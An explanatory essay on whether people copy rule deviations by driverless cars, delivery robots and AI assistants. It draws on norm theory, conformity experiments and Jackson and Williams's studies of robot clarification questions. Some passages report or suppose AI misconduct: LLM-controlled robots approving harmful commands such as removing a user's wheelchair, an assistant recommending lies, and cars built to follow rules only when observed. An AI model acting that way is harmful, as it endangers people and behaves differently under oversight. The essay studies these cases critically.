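# Robots and AI assistants as unintended norm setters for the people who imitate them

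## How a machine can set a norm without anyone intending it

A social norm is an informal rule about how to behave in a group, such as returning favours, telling the truth, or letting passengers off the train before boarding. People learn these rules largely by watching one another, and the rules change as behaviour changes. Driverless cars, delivery robots and AI assistants now act or give advice in front of many people, and they sometimes depart slightly from the rules. This raises the empirical question of whether people copy machines, and the ethical question of whether a machine's act is any worse because people copy it.

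Three invented cases illustrate the problem. A driverless car reaches a stop line at an empty junction, slows to walking pace and rolls through. A delivery robot crosses a quiet street on red while several pedestrians wait at the kerb. A woman asks an AI assistant what to say to a friend who cooked a bad dinner, and the assistant advises her to say the dinner was delicious.

Each is a small rule deviation, meaning a minor departure from a law, instruction or social rule that does little harm by itself. (The assistant recommends a lie rather than telling one.) These deviations can create a norm even if nobody behind the machines meant to teach anyone anything. The car's engineers may have wanted a smoother ride, the robot's maker quicker deliveries, and the assistant's developer tactful answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes norms as the unplanned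 result of individuals' interaction and likens them to a grammar, which defines what is acceptable although no one designed it.

### What others do and what others approve of

A descriptive norm is what people believe others in their situation do, while an injunctive norm is what they believe others approve or disapprove of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) drew this distinction in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, based on research on littering, and argued that the two kinds of norm can conflict. Wrappers on a path are evidence that people litter there, even if nearly everyone who walks along it disapproves.

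The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri bases her theory of norms on beliefs of this sort. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), she argues that a social norm rests on two expectations and a conditional preference. People hold an empirical expectation when they believe that enough of the relevant group follows the rule. They hold a normative expectation when they believe that enough of the group thinks one ought to follow it, and may punish those who don't. People prefer to follow the rule provided they hold both expectations. If the expectations disappear, so does the behaviour, whatever people privately think of the rule. Empirical expectations roughly correspond to descriptive norms, and normative expectations to injunctive ones.

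Imitation matters because people's preference for following a social norm is conditional on what others do. A moral norm, in Bicchieri's sense, binds people regardless of what others do. She tests the difference by asking whether other people's conduct works as an excuse. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but "my fellow soldiers did it too" does not excuse murder. Rolling through an empty junction and praising a bad dinner are like not paying dues. Other people's conduct works as an excuse for them, so a change in visible conduct can loosen the rules. Stopping at the line is also a legal duty, and the statute stays in force however many drivers ignore it, but the social norm around it can still weaken.

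Whether a norm survives can depend on how many people break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an honest community. If one dishonest newcomer arrives, people respond with hostility and perhaps expulsion, and the norm survives. If a large band of thieves moves in, people eventually stop expecting honesty from others and find no reason to be honest themselves, and the norm disappears. A fleet of cars running the same software is more like the band of thieves than the single newcomer.

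### Which expectation a machine could change

The most direct effect would be on empirical expectations, and it depends on whether the onlooker counts the machine as one of the group. Suppose a driver watches twenty cars use a junction in a week, and thirteen of them, or 65 per cent, stop fully. She stops too, as long as she thinks at least 60 per cent of drivers do. Three driverless cars then roll through without stopping. If she counts them as drivers, only thirteen cars in twenty-three have stopped, or 57 per cent, which no longer meets her condition for stopping. If she thinks of them as a sort of tram, the figure is still 65 per cent. The numbers are made up, but the mechanism is Bicchieri's. People differ over how many others must follow a norm before they will follow it too, and they act on whether they believe the group has reached that threshold.

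A shift much smaller than eight points may be enough to sway some people. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, reports a 2021 replication of the littering research in which even a single piece of litter could lead people to litter.

A car or a delivery robot has more difficulty changing normative expectations, because onlookers have little reason to think it has views on what pedestrians ought to do. Any effect has to come through the people around the machine. An onlooker may reason that the company tested this manoeuvre and the regulator allowed it, so the authorities must think it acceptable. She may notice that nobody honked. Or she may move from an empirical expectation to a normative one, since people have, as Bicchieri puts it, an ingrained tendency to conclude that what is must be right or good.

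The assistant's case is different because its advice is already about what is acceptable. A reply such as "most people would say something kind here, and your friend will appreciate it" addresses both expectations, about what other people do and about what they approve of.

It matters whether a machine changes people's beliefs about what others do or about what others approve of. *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, a later set of littering experiments, found that drawing attention to the injunctive norm (what people approve of) reduced littering in clean and dirty places alike, and also in places other than the one where the reminder came. Drawing attention to the descriptive norm (what people do) had a much less general effect. The experiments did not involve machines, but if the same holds for them, a robot that only changes beliefs about what people do at one crossing may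 not change much anywhere else.

Theorists also disagree about whether such a change counts as a change of norm. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets beside Bicchieri's, hold that a norm exists when a significant proportion of a group has attitudes supporting a principle and a significant proportion knows this. For them the point of norms is that people hold each other to account. By that standard, if everyone on a street has started to follow robots across on red, but still thinks it wrong and is still ready to blame others for it, they have kept the norm and stopped obeying it. On Bicchieri's theory the norm is in worse shape, because it has lost one of its two supports, the expectation that other people will wait. The disagreement matters less than it seems to for judging the robot, because the extra crossings happen whichever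 theory is right.

### Following others to be right and following others to fit in

People go along with a group for at least two reasons, and the classic evidence comes from a task with no moral content. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) seated one student among six to eight others who were secretly working for him. Each person had to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, a task that people judging alone get wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students Asch tested went along with it 36.8 per cent of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

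Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, replicated the result with 210 people at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33 per cent. Paying for correct answers lowered it to 25 per cent, so errors were still common even when they cost people money.

When Asch interviewed his students, some of those who yielded had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others right. Following others because they seem to know the right answer is called informational conformity. Some took their disagreement for a defect in themselves and wanted at all costs to hide it. They showed normative conformity, which means following others to fit in or avoid disapproval.

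Deutsch and Gerard drew this distinction in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, published in the same year as Asch's article. To try to separate the two motives, they repeated Asch's task face to face, and then with partitions between the participants and a panel of lights that supposedly showed the others' answers. The other participants were real, but an accomplice controlled the lights with switches. Across 24 misleading rounds, the average participant made 7.1 errors face to face and 5.9 behind the partition. When the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, so that each person's answers affected everyone's chances, errors behind the partition rose to 12.5. Seven of the fifteen participants in that version spontaneously mentioned a sense of obligation to the others. Participants conformed to the lights because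 they believed the lights showed other people's judgments.

Comparing public and private answers gives a rough measure of each motive. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) cites an Asch-type experiment in which conformity fell from 43 per cent when people answered in public to 12.5 per cent when they answered in private. The drop is the normative share. The conformity that remains in private, compared with an error rate of 1 per cent without group pressure, is the informational share, which is present even when the right answer is easy to see.

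Informational conformity could easily extend to machines. A pedestrian may follow the delivery robot because she assumes its sensors have checked the road. She has then learned something about the traffic, but not about whether crossing there is acceptable. Normative conformity fits less well, since the robot cannot think less of her for staying put. It could still arise indirectly, once two or three other pedestrians have followed the robot and she is alone at the kerb.

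Asch's variations also suggest that a lone machine could have little influence when it opposes one person, but more when it breaks a group's unanimity. Students facing one person who gave wrong answers erred 3.6 per cent of the time, against 13.6 per cent with two opponents and 31.8 per cent with three, after which larger groups added little. But a single ally who answered correctly cut the majority's influence to a quarter, and even a dissenter whose answers were further from the truth than the majority's brought errors down to 9 per cent. A robot that crosses past a waiting crowd resembles that dissenter more than it resembles the lone opponent, because it ends the crowd's unanimity whether or not anyone wants to be like it. Asch's dissenters were human, though, and *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021) reports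 that attempts to reproduce normative conformity with robots have had mixed results.

### Demonstration, advice and exposure

A machine's deviation can reach human behaviour by three routes, and it is easy to take evidence about one for evidence about another.

A machine demonstrates a behaviour when people see it act. For example, a driver may watch the self-driving car ahead of her roll through a stop sign. She gets no explanation, so she has to decide for herself whether the manoeuvre was permitted or a fault. If she decides it was a fault, she has little reason to copy it.

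When an assistant gives advice, it recommends an action and usually gives a reason. The advice is private, so it doesn't change anyone else's idea of what people do until the user acts on it. But the same assistant may be giving similar advice to a very large number of people that evening, none of whom can see the others.

Exposure means that people absorb a style or habit from long contact with a machine, often without noticing. Someone who has read an assistant's tactful drafts for a year may start smoothing things over in her own words. In Bicchieri's account, people learn many norms through repeated encounters and then apply them automatically as default rules until conforming becomes too burdensome. People can follow a habit acquired that way without judging anew what others do or approve of, which makes the habit hard to detect by asking them. Even in the line experiment, where the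 pressure was blatant, everyone who yielded to the majority underestimated how often they had done it.

### Computers as social actors

The well-known "computers are social actors" hypothesis gives some reason to expect that people will copy machines, but it does not settle the question. The communication researcher Clifford Nass and others proposed that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to each other, even while knowing that a computer does not warrant it. For instance, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when that same computer presented the question than when a different one did.

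The hypothesis also applies to how computers influence people. In *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), 56 students ranked twelve objects by their value for survival in a desert, discussed the list with a computer, and ranked them again. The program based its ranking on each student's first one so that the two always differed by the same amount. Students who expected to be evaluated jointly with the computer moved significantly closer to its ranking than those who expected to be evaluated alone. Calling the student and computer "the blue team" made no difference.

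None of this shows that people copy what machines do. The students were taking advice on a factual puzzle with a shared stake in the result, and no rule was at issue. More basically, copying someone depends on taking them as a guide to one's own conduct, which politeness does not require. For example, adults are polite to toddlers without copying their table manners.

People also seem to follow machines for different reasons than they follow other people. Zonca and colleagues asked 75 people to estimate lengths, then showed them estimates they believed came from another person, the humanoid robot iCub or a computer. In fact, one algorithm produced all of these estimates. Participants shifted furthest towards the robot's estimates, especially in the early rounds. But how far they followed a machine depended on how competent they thought it was, whereas social considerations also influenced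 how far they followed a human partner. The result fits the view that people show informational but not normative conformity to machines, at least in a task where the partner is out of sight.

In their review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. They describe an experiment in which bots were better than humans at getting their partners to cooperate, until the partners learned they were dealing with bots. If the same behaviour has a different effect once people know its source, we can't assume that findings about how people imitate each other also apply to driverless cars, which nobody mistakes for people.

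Whether people copy machines has to be tested separately for each route by which they might do so. Suppose at least some people do. The car did no damage when it rolled through the empty junction, but a driver who saw it picks up the habit, does the same at a busier corner, and hits a cyclist. Her own choice came between the car's act and the injury, and no engineer wanted either. Should the copying count when someone judges what the car did?

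## The view that a deviation should be judged by what it teaches people

On one view, the car's act can be wrong because people copy it, even if the car itself hurt nobody. People already reason this way about each other. A father who would cross an empty street on a red light if he were alone may think he ought to wait when his daughter is with him, because she might copy him next week at a busier crossing when he isn't there.

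Applied to machines, the argument runs as follows:

1. People copy some of what they see machines do, and act on some of what machines recommend.
2. Many copies of one design operate in public, so a very large number of people encounter the same deviation.
3. Some of those people take the machine to be competent, or assume that a company or regulator authorised what it did, and this makes them readier to copy it.
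4. A copied act can do harm where the original did none, because the person copying it acts in a different place and often with less information.
5. Designers can foresee all this and could make the machine behave differently.
6. Foreseeable effects on what other people do count for or against an act, even when those people choose freely.
7. So a small rule deviation by a machine can be wrong because of the behaviour it is likely to spread, even if it does no harm itself.

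Only the sixth statement is a moral premise. Someone who thinks the driver alone is responsible for her crash will reject it whatever the facts are. The first five statements are factual and mostly matters of degree, so the argument may succeed for one deviation and fail for another.

The premises about competence and harm reinforce each other. A driverless car may be able to roll through a junction safely because its sensors cover a side road that a hedge hides from human drivers. The sensors make the manoeuvre safe and give onlookers a reason to trust it, but a driver who copies it still cannot see the side road.

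The amount of harm depends heavily on how people copy what they see, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10,000 driverless cars each roll through 20 stop lines a day, with one human driver watching each time. That makes 200,000 sightings a day. If one sighting in a thousand leads the watching driver to roll through one extra stop line, the fleet causes 73,000 extra rolled stops a year. If one in 100,000 of those rolled stops injures someone, the drivers who copy the fleet cause roughly three injuries every four years. If each of those drivers instead picks up a habit and rolls through one line a day for a hundred days, they cause 73 injuries a year.

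### Why a question can sound like consent

The computer scientists Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams, of the Colorado School of Mines, developed a version of this argument for robots that talk, and tested part of it. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), they start from research suggesting that people blame robots much as they blame other people, and can come to see robots as members of their own group. A community's moral norms depend on its members to follow them, pass them on and enforce them. If people treat a robot as a member, then a robot that breaks a norm, or merely seems willing to, could weaken the norm much as a person could. Their argument extends the "computers are social actors" hypothesis from politeness to morality.

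The robot in their main example only asks a question, which breaks no rule. A command such as "bring me the cup" is ambiguous when there are two cups, so a well-designed robot asks which one the speaker wants. Dialogue systems of the time generated this question as soon as they detected the ambiguity, before checking whether the command was acceptable. A robot told to punch Sean would therefore ask whether the speaker meant Sean McColl or Sean Bailey. Even if it would have refused in either case, nobody listening could know that. If it later refused to punch Sean Bailey, it still would not have ruled out punching Sean McColl.

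Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, explain the misunderstanding with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Listeners normally assume that a speaker asks only for relevant information that the speaker needs. If the robot would refuse to punch any of the Seans, it doesn't need to know which one the person meant. A listener who assumes the robot has a reason to ask will therefore conclude that it would punch at least one of them.

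### What the experiments found

Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, asked 47 Americans recruited through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to imagine a robot with some basic ethical training in front of two computers that were important laboratory equipment. Participants rated how morally permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of the computers, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). They then imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer and hearing it ask which one they meant, and gave their ratings again.

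The average rating rose from 2.38 to 3.83, which is still slightly on the impermissible side of the midpoint. The answers also varied more the second time, so some people probably changed their ratings a lot and others hardly at all. Participants also became more likely to think that the robot would consider the destruction permissible, and that it would obey.

There was no control group, so the rise might have come simply from answering the same questions twice in about four minutes. Jackson and Williams (2018) added one in *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?*. Of 60 new participants, 31 read the command to destroy the computer and 29 read a harmless command to inspect it. In both versions the robot asked which computer the speaker meant. Ratings of how permissible it would be to destroy a computer rose more among those who had read the destructive command.

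The 2019 experiment replaced the text with video. Its 58 participants first watched a person chat with Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, about an experiment that had been running all night on one of the computers behind them. Half then saw the person ask Pepper to inspect "the computer", and the other half saw the person ask it to knock the computer over. Pepper asked whether the person meant the one on the left or the one on the right. Participants' own ratings increased by about one standard deviation more in the group that saw the destructive request, with a 95 per cent credible interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.6. Psychologists usually call an effect of this size large, though the interval is wide. The effect was about the same size as among the earlier participants, who had imagined giving the order themselves instead of watching someone else give it.

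Jackson and Williams acknowledge an obvious alternative explanation, that the human's request alone changed the ratings. A viewer who sees someone calmly ask for a computer to be knocked over may suppose there is a good reason for it. In a later experiment that bears on this, Jackson and Williams (2022) showed all 80 participants the same person, alone in the office with Pepper, asking it to steal the cash box. In one version, Pepper asked whether the person meant the green box or the red one. In the other, it said it could not steal either one because stealing was forbidden. People who heard the refusal considered the theft less permissible.

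Since both groups heard the same request, the robot's reply must account for the difference. But nobody gave a rating beforehand, and no group heard the request without a reply, so the refusal may have made people stricter while the question had no effect. The video also stopped before the person could choose a box and the robot could refuse to take it. Showing that exchange might have narrowed the gap.

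The researchers report their results as Bayes factors, which measure the strength of the evidence for an effect rather than its size. A Bayes factor of 100 means that the data are 100 times more likely if the predicted effect exists than if it doesn't.

| Experiment | People | Format | Comparison | Bayes factor, participants' own judgment | Bayes factor, the robot's supposed judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
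| Williams and colleagues, 2018 | 47 | Text | Before and after, no control group | 1,069 | 1,319 |
| Jackson and Williams, 2018 | 60 | Text | "Destroy" and "inspect" | 106.8 | 9,397.6 |
| Jackson and Williams, 2019 | 58 | Video | "Knock over" and "inspect" | 309.6 | 331.1 |
| Jackson and Williams, 2022 | 80 | Video | Question and refusal | 18.7 | 12,924.4 |

The second and fourth experiments give far stronger evidence that people changed their minds about the robot than that they changed their own moral judgment. The 2022 result for their own judgment is the weakest of the four, and it comes from the comparison that best isolates the effect of the robot's reply.

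Jackson and Williams have replicated their own finding. They used the results of the controlled text experiment as the starting assumption for analysing the video experiment and obtained a replication Bayes factor of 2,103.5 for participants' own judgments. They note that this was not a direct replication, because they had changed the format, the robot and the participant's role. Nobody outside their group appears to have repeated the experiments.

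### From changed ratings to weaker norms

These ratings fall far short of showing that robots weaken norms in society, partly because participants rated whether it would be permissible for *the robot* to destroy a computer, not whether it would be permissible for a person. Someone could decide that a robot may knock over whatever its owner tells it to and still be just as strict with her colleagues. The norm among people would weaken only if she also applied her conclusion about the robot to them.

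The ratings may also reflect beliefs about the facts. Jackson and Williams wonder whether participants concluded that damaging important equipment was acceptable, that these computers were not important after all, or that the robot's creator had a good reason for letting it destroy them. Only the first conclusion would be a change in moral outlook. A person who decides that the computer must be scrap still holds the norm against destroying valuable equipment but thinks it doesn't apply here.

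A rating records what one person privately thinks, but on Bicchieri's theory a social norm depends on what people expect of each other. If viewers each become a little more tolerant but still expect others to object, the norm may continue as before. It would start to weaken once they acted on their tolerance in front of others or noticed that nobody objected any more. In a real laboratory, unlike in a ten-second video, a colleague might well shout at the robot to leave the computer alone.

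Jackson and Williams are careful in most of their claims. They write of norms weakening "within the current context", point out that they have only survey answers, and ask whether the effect would last after people leave the room. They are bolder in suggesting that robots may influence morality more profoundly than other technologies. In *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, they admit that they never compared the robot with a human who asked the same question. A human assistant who asked which cash box to steal might have had more influence than the robot, or less.

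The experiments give some support to the premise about authorisation. A machine's reply lasting a few seconds can probably change what people say is permissible in the immediate situation. The experiments don't test the premise that people copy machines, because no participant had the chance to knock over a computer or steal anything.

They also fit some of the three opening cases better than others. The assistant that recommends praising a bad dinner uses language, as Pepper does, but it gives advice, so experiments on advice from language models are more direct evidence about it. The car doesn't use language at all. Jackson and Williams accept that driverless cars might change how people drive, for instance by all keeping the same distance from the vehicle in front. But they describe this influence as "passive, incidental, and unintentional" and regard talking robots as more significant.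 This distinction makes little difference to the numbered argument, because a cyclist hurt by a driver who picked up a habit from the car is no better off if the car's influence was accidental.

### What designers would have to do

A designer who accepted the argument would make the machine follow rules where people can see it, even when breaking them would be safe. The car, for example, would come to a full stop at the empty junction. *Voice in the Machine*, a 2023 column by Williams and five colleagues, recommends that robots consider the side effects of their words and actions before choosing them, since people read intentions into even simple behaviour.

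Keeping rules that seem pointless has some theoretical support. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) simulated groups of 100 agents who depended on each other to punish rule-breakers. Some rules protected people, while others, which the researchers call silly rules, benefited nobody directly, as with dress codes. The silly rules gave agents extra chances to learn, at no risk, how many others were willing to punish. When the researchers falsely signalled that too few agents would punish, groups with many silly rules that were little burden to follow kept more of their members. When too few agents were in fact willing to punish, those groups broke up sooner, which was appropriate because membership was no longer worthwhile.

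Stopping at an empty junction resembles obeying a silly rule, because nobody gains from it on that occasion. But the agents in the simulation learned from seeing who was ready to punish, and a car stopping doesn't show that. The silly rules also helped only when they were a very small burden. When signalling a readiness to punish used up 2 per cent of what was at stake in an important interaction, groups with many silly rules soon collapsed.

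The designer would also make the machine refuse openly, and Jackson and Williams describe a method for this. When a command is ambiguous, the robot simulates each possible meaning and checks whether it could carry it out without doing anything forbidden. If several meanings pass, it asks the speaker to choose among them. If only one passes, the robot says it will assume that meaning and proceeds. If none passes, it explains for each one why it can't carry it out. For example, if someone tells the robot to fetch "the vase" when one vase is plastic and the other is too fragile to move, it says it assumes the speaker wants the plastic one and explains why it can't fetch the other.

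Refusing a request openly can hurt a robot's standing with people. Jackson and Williams report an experiment in which people liked the robot less when it bluntly refused a mildly improper request, and judged it not harsh enough when it politely refused a seriously improper one. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation Response* (2022) therefore argues that the moral value of a robot's rebuke should be proportional to the embarrassment it may cause. But Williams and his co-authors warn that people may take a robot's weak response to a sexist remark as tacit approval.

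The problem has persisted since the dialogue systems of 2018. PsyPost's *LLM-powered robots are prone to discriminatory and dangerous behavior* describes tests of language models as robot controllers. Every model approved at least one command that could cause severe harm, and several accepted an instruction to take away a user's wheelchair or cane. The mistaken impression that a question leaves is minor by comparison. A robot that carries out such an order in front of others gives them far more reason to think it acceptable.

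Finally, when a machine has to break a rule, it should say why. This recommendation rests on inference, because Jackson and Williams tested a robot that gave a reason for refusing, not for breaking a rule. Onlookers who get no explanation will make one up, and they may decide that the rule no longer matters. A delivery robot that crosses on red could announce that it is carrying urgent medicine, which most people at the kerb can see does not apply to them. "The road is clear" would be a worse reason, because any pedestrian could use it too, despite having worse eyesight and no sensors.

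### When every public act becomes a lesson

One objection is that the argument applies too broadly. People could also copy how a delivery robot parks, how loudly it beeps or which side of a puddle it passes on. If a rolling stop counts as teaching people how to drive, then everything a machine does in public teaches them something, and no designer could vet it all.

Defenders of the view can accept that any public act might teach something but deny that most of these lessons matter. Copying is a reason against an act only if it changes what people do and the change does harm. If every onlooker walked round the puddle on the same side as the robot, nobody would be worse off. When a car stops at a red light, drivers who already stop there learn nothing new. The argument has force where a rule restrains people who are tempted to break it and their restraint protects someone, as with stop lines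 and red lights.

The example a deviation sets can also be a reason to break a rule. When a car crosses a solid line on a clear road to give a cyclist more room, it sets an example that many cyclists would like other drivers to follow. Concern about imitation therefore doesn't give designers a general reason to make machines obey every rule.

The white lie is harder to judge, because people disagree about whether more tactful lying would be bad. Judging it by what it teaches means looking at what people will copy, but we need another standard to decide whether the result is worse. And if nearly everyone already praises bad dinners, the assistant's advice may change little.

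Another difficulty is that the argument gives no reason to object to deviations that nobody sees. A company could program its cars to stop fully when a human driver is nearby and roll through when the road is deserted. On the premises above, that is the ideal design. Many people would find it objectionable, and if it became public, drivers might learn to follow rules only when someone is watching. That risk gives the company some reason not to do it, but anyone who thinks the design would be wrong even if it stayed secret needs a different argument.

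The argument is also weaker against one car on one evening than against the whole fleet. If each driver who copies the car rolls through one extra stop line, then on the invented figures a single roll-through by the car has a one in 100 million chance of leading to an injury through imitation. The risk becomes serious only when added up over millions of roll-throughs, and even then each injury depends on a driver who chose not to stop.

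## The view that a deviation should be judged by its own effects

On the opposite view, the driver who copies the car is responsible for her crash. The car's roll through the empty junction was right or wrong depending on how it affected the people directly involved, such as its passengers and anyone on the side road. If the roll endangered none of them, another driver's later decision to do the same elsewhere doesn't make it worse.

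Under this view, machines still can't ignore rules. A delivery robot that crosses on red and makes a van brake hard has done harm whether or not anyone copies it. The view also gives a company no reason to program its cars to come to a full stop only when a human driver is watching, because rolling through a stop sign poses the same risk to cross traffic either way.

### What strict compliance costs

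Some deviations are safer or kinder than compliance. A driverless car may have to cross a stop line on red to let an ambulance through. A delivery robot that obeys a jammed crossing signal may spend hours blocking the dropped kerb that a wheelchair user needs. A man in an unhappy marriage may do better to tell his dying mother that it is happy, and an assistant that could only recommend the truth would be little help to him.

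People who judge deviations by what they teach can accept all of these, since a large benefit may outweigh a bad example. They disagree with the present view mainly about deviations with small benefits, like the rolling stop, but these benefits add up across a fleet just as small harms do. If the fleet in the earlier example saves three seconds at each rolled stop, it saves about 167 hours a day. Attempts to make robotaxis more assertive rest on similar reasoning, since a car that gives way to everyone holds up the traffic behind it. Cars and delivery robots also do nearly everything in public, so a ban on visible deviations would rule out almost all deviations, including the useful ones.

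### Whether onlookers can tell the difference

Drivers who see an ambulance pass a red light don't conclude that they may do the same. If pedestrians think of a delivery robot similarly, as a small, slow device with sensors they lack, seeing it cross on red gives them little reason to do the same. Even children distinguish devices from people in some experiments. Jackson and Williams's findings are compatible with this view, because their participants judged only what a robot may do.

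The ambulance, however, has a siren and a well-known exemption, which the rolling car lacks. A driver behind the car may not realise that its sensors cover the side road behind the hedge. Others may understand the difference and copy the car anyway because they are late. Those who want to judge the car by its own effects therefore need an argument that still holds if many people copy the car.

### How another person's choice can break the chain

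The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known version of that argument in *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959. They started from the fact that every harm has many necessary conditions. A forest fire needs oxygen, for example, but nobody calls oxygen its cause. As Summers (2018) explains in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Hart and Honoré thought that people single out either abnormal events or free, deliberate human acts as causes.

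In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. The flames are about to die when a second person, acting independently, pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. They held that the second act displaces the first as the cause because it was a free, deliberate and informed choice. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, people would trace the fire back to the cigarette.

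Ordinary people seem to reason this way too. Summers describes an experiment based on the same example, in which participants gave more causal importance to a person who fanned the flames than to wind that did so. Later experiments found that people favored human causes even when the human act and the natural event were equally likely to produce the outcome.

English criminal law has applied the principle firmly. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a person who supplies an illegal drug is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes it and dies. If the supplier did not cause the death, a car company can argue that it has even less to do with the crash of the driver who copied its car, because it gave her neither a product nor advice.

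The principle is compatible with the fact that people influence each other. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the criminal courts, notes that the legal scholar Glanville Williams defended it while accepting that scientists can study the causes of human behaviour. He meant it as a rule for assigning responsibility. Someone who adopts it can therefore accept that people copy machines, and even accept an estimate of the resulting injuries, but deny that those injuries count against the machine, on the grounds that a person's choice to copy should not be treated like a natural event.

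The principle fits the copying driver less well than the person with the petrol. Hart and Honoré originally required that the second person intend the harm. The driver only means to save time, so under that requirement her choice would not break the causal link between the car and the injured cyclist. In their second edition they called this requirement a mistake, and required only that the second person treat the existing situation as an opportunity. But the driver already had the opportunity to roll through, so the car gave her at most the idea.

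In Glanville Williams's scheme, the law deals with influence over another person's crime through its rules on accomplices, who aid, abet, counsel or procure it. Rolling through a junction in front of another driver is none of these, whereas an AI assistant's advice looks much more like counselling.

### Copying that designers foresee or encourage

Courts often hold the first person responsible even when someone else later made a considered choice. In *Blaue*, a stabbing victim refused a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds, and the court still held that her attacker caused her death. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that the "free, deliberate and informed" test cannot explain such decisions and that a principle from the philosopher Joel Feinberg is better. Feinberg held that the more expectable a person's reaction is, the less likely it is to break the chain of causation, even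 if the reaction is voluntary.

Feinberg's approach leads to a mixed answer about the car. Copying is to be expected, because even if only one sighting in a thousand leads to it, a company with a large fleet can be practically certain that some drivers will copy the car. But Feinberg also asked how strongly the first person influenced the second, and here the influence is slight. The other 999 drivers saw the same thing and carried on as before, so the copying driver's own impatience explains most of what she did.

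Encouragement can also keep the first person responsible, especially when that person wants the harm. In *Field*, a man who stood to inherit from his victim secretly drugged him for months, then plied him with whisky, hoping he would drink himself to death. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction even though the victim knew he was drinking whisky and accepted it. No car designer hopes that drivers will copy a rolling stop, so this reason for holding the first person responsible doesn't apply to the car.

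The view is harder to apply to advice, because the person who acts on it is often an informed adult. If the effects of her choice were always attributed to her alone, an assistant that explained how to cheat a business partner would have no bad effects of its own. Few people would accept that conclusion. A more plausible version counts the recommended act among the effects of the advice and excludes only what people later do on their own initiative. The advice to praise the bad dinner is then judged by how the lie affects the user and the friend who cooked. If the user lies to her sister the following week without asking anyone, that lie does not count as an effect of the advice.

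### An adult and a child at the same crossing

Suppose a delivery robot at a red signal detects a six-second gap in the traffic and crosses in four seconds. A woman steps off the kerb two seconds after it. She needs five seconds to cross, so she is still in the road when a van arrives and hits her. On another day, the same thing happens to a seven-year-old boy. The robot touched and delayed nobody on either occasion.

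The woman's choice meets Hart and Honoré's conditions. Nobody pressured her, and she saw the red signal and decided to cross anyway. She knew that traffic might come and that she could look for it herself. If she assumed that the gap in traffic the robot used would last long enough for her too, she was careless about a risk she understood. Under the intervening-choice principle, she was responsible for crossing, and the robot did not cause her injury.

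The boy's choice does not meet these conditions. Glanville Williams required that the later person have "reached responsible years" and know fully what he is doing. A seven-year-old may be unable to judge the van's speed, and may not realise that the robot checked the road only for itself. His decision to follow it is more like a breeze that spreads a fire than a person who deliberately pours petrol on it. Someone who judges the robot by its own effects must therefore count the boy's injury among them if the designers could have foreseen it, as they could outside a primary school at half past three but hardly on an industrial estate at four in the morning.

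So both views would have the robot wait when there are children at the kerb. They differ when only adults are watching, since a robot judged by its own effects may then use the gap. That policy depends on recognising children reliably. A robot that can't tell should wait, because mistaking a short adult for a child delays it by a few seconds, while the opposite mistake could lead to a child's death.

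Age matters here because it usually indicates how much someone knows and how well they can judge. A blind man who hears the robot set off and assumes the light has changed doesn't know he is crossing on red, so his choice isn't informed either. If the boy's father was standing next to him looking at his phone, the father is also at fault, but that doesn't make the boy's choice any freer.

### Whether people punish an advised wrongdoer less

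English judges often say that they decide such questions by common sense, so it matters whom ordinary people hold responsible. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested this with real money in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* Sixty people chose between keeping all 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice from another person or from the language model GPT-4, and others read none.

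A representative sample of 633 Americans then evaluated such choices, knowing what the advice had recommended and whether a person or an AI had written it. For each choice, an evaluator could spend up to 20 of her own points on punishment, and each point took three from the person who had chosen. Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on a selfish choice made without advice, 4.34 when the advice had recommended selfishness, and 6.12 when the person had ignored advice to be generous. Selfish advice thus reduced the punishment by about a fifth. The source of the advice made no difference, with averages of 4.33 points after selfish advice from an AI and 4.35 after selfish advice from a person.

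Some of the leniency may have been a reward for following advice of any kind, since evaluators were also slightly kinder to generous people who had followed advice than to those who had defied it. But this gap was more than three times as large for selfish choices. Evaluators apparently took the advice as evidence of how wilful the selfishness was. The advice should not have mattered if they thought a free choice made earlier influences irrelevant, and they should have cut the punishment by much more than a fifth if they thought the adviser took over responsibility.

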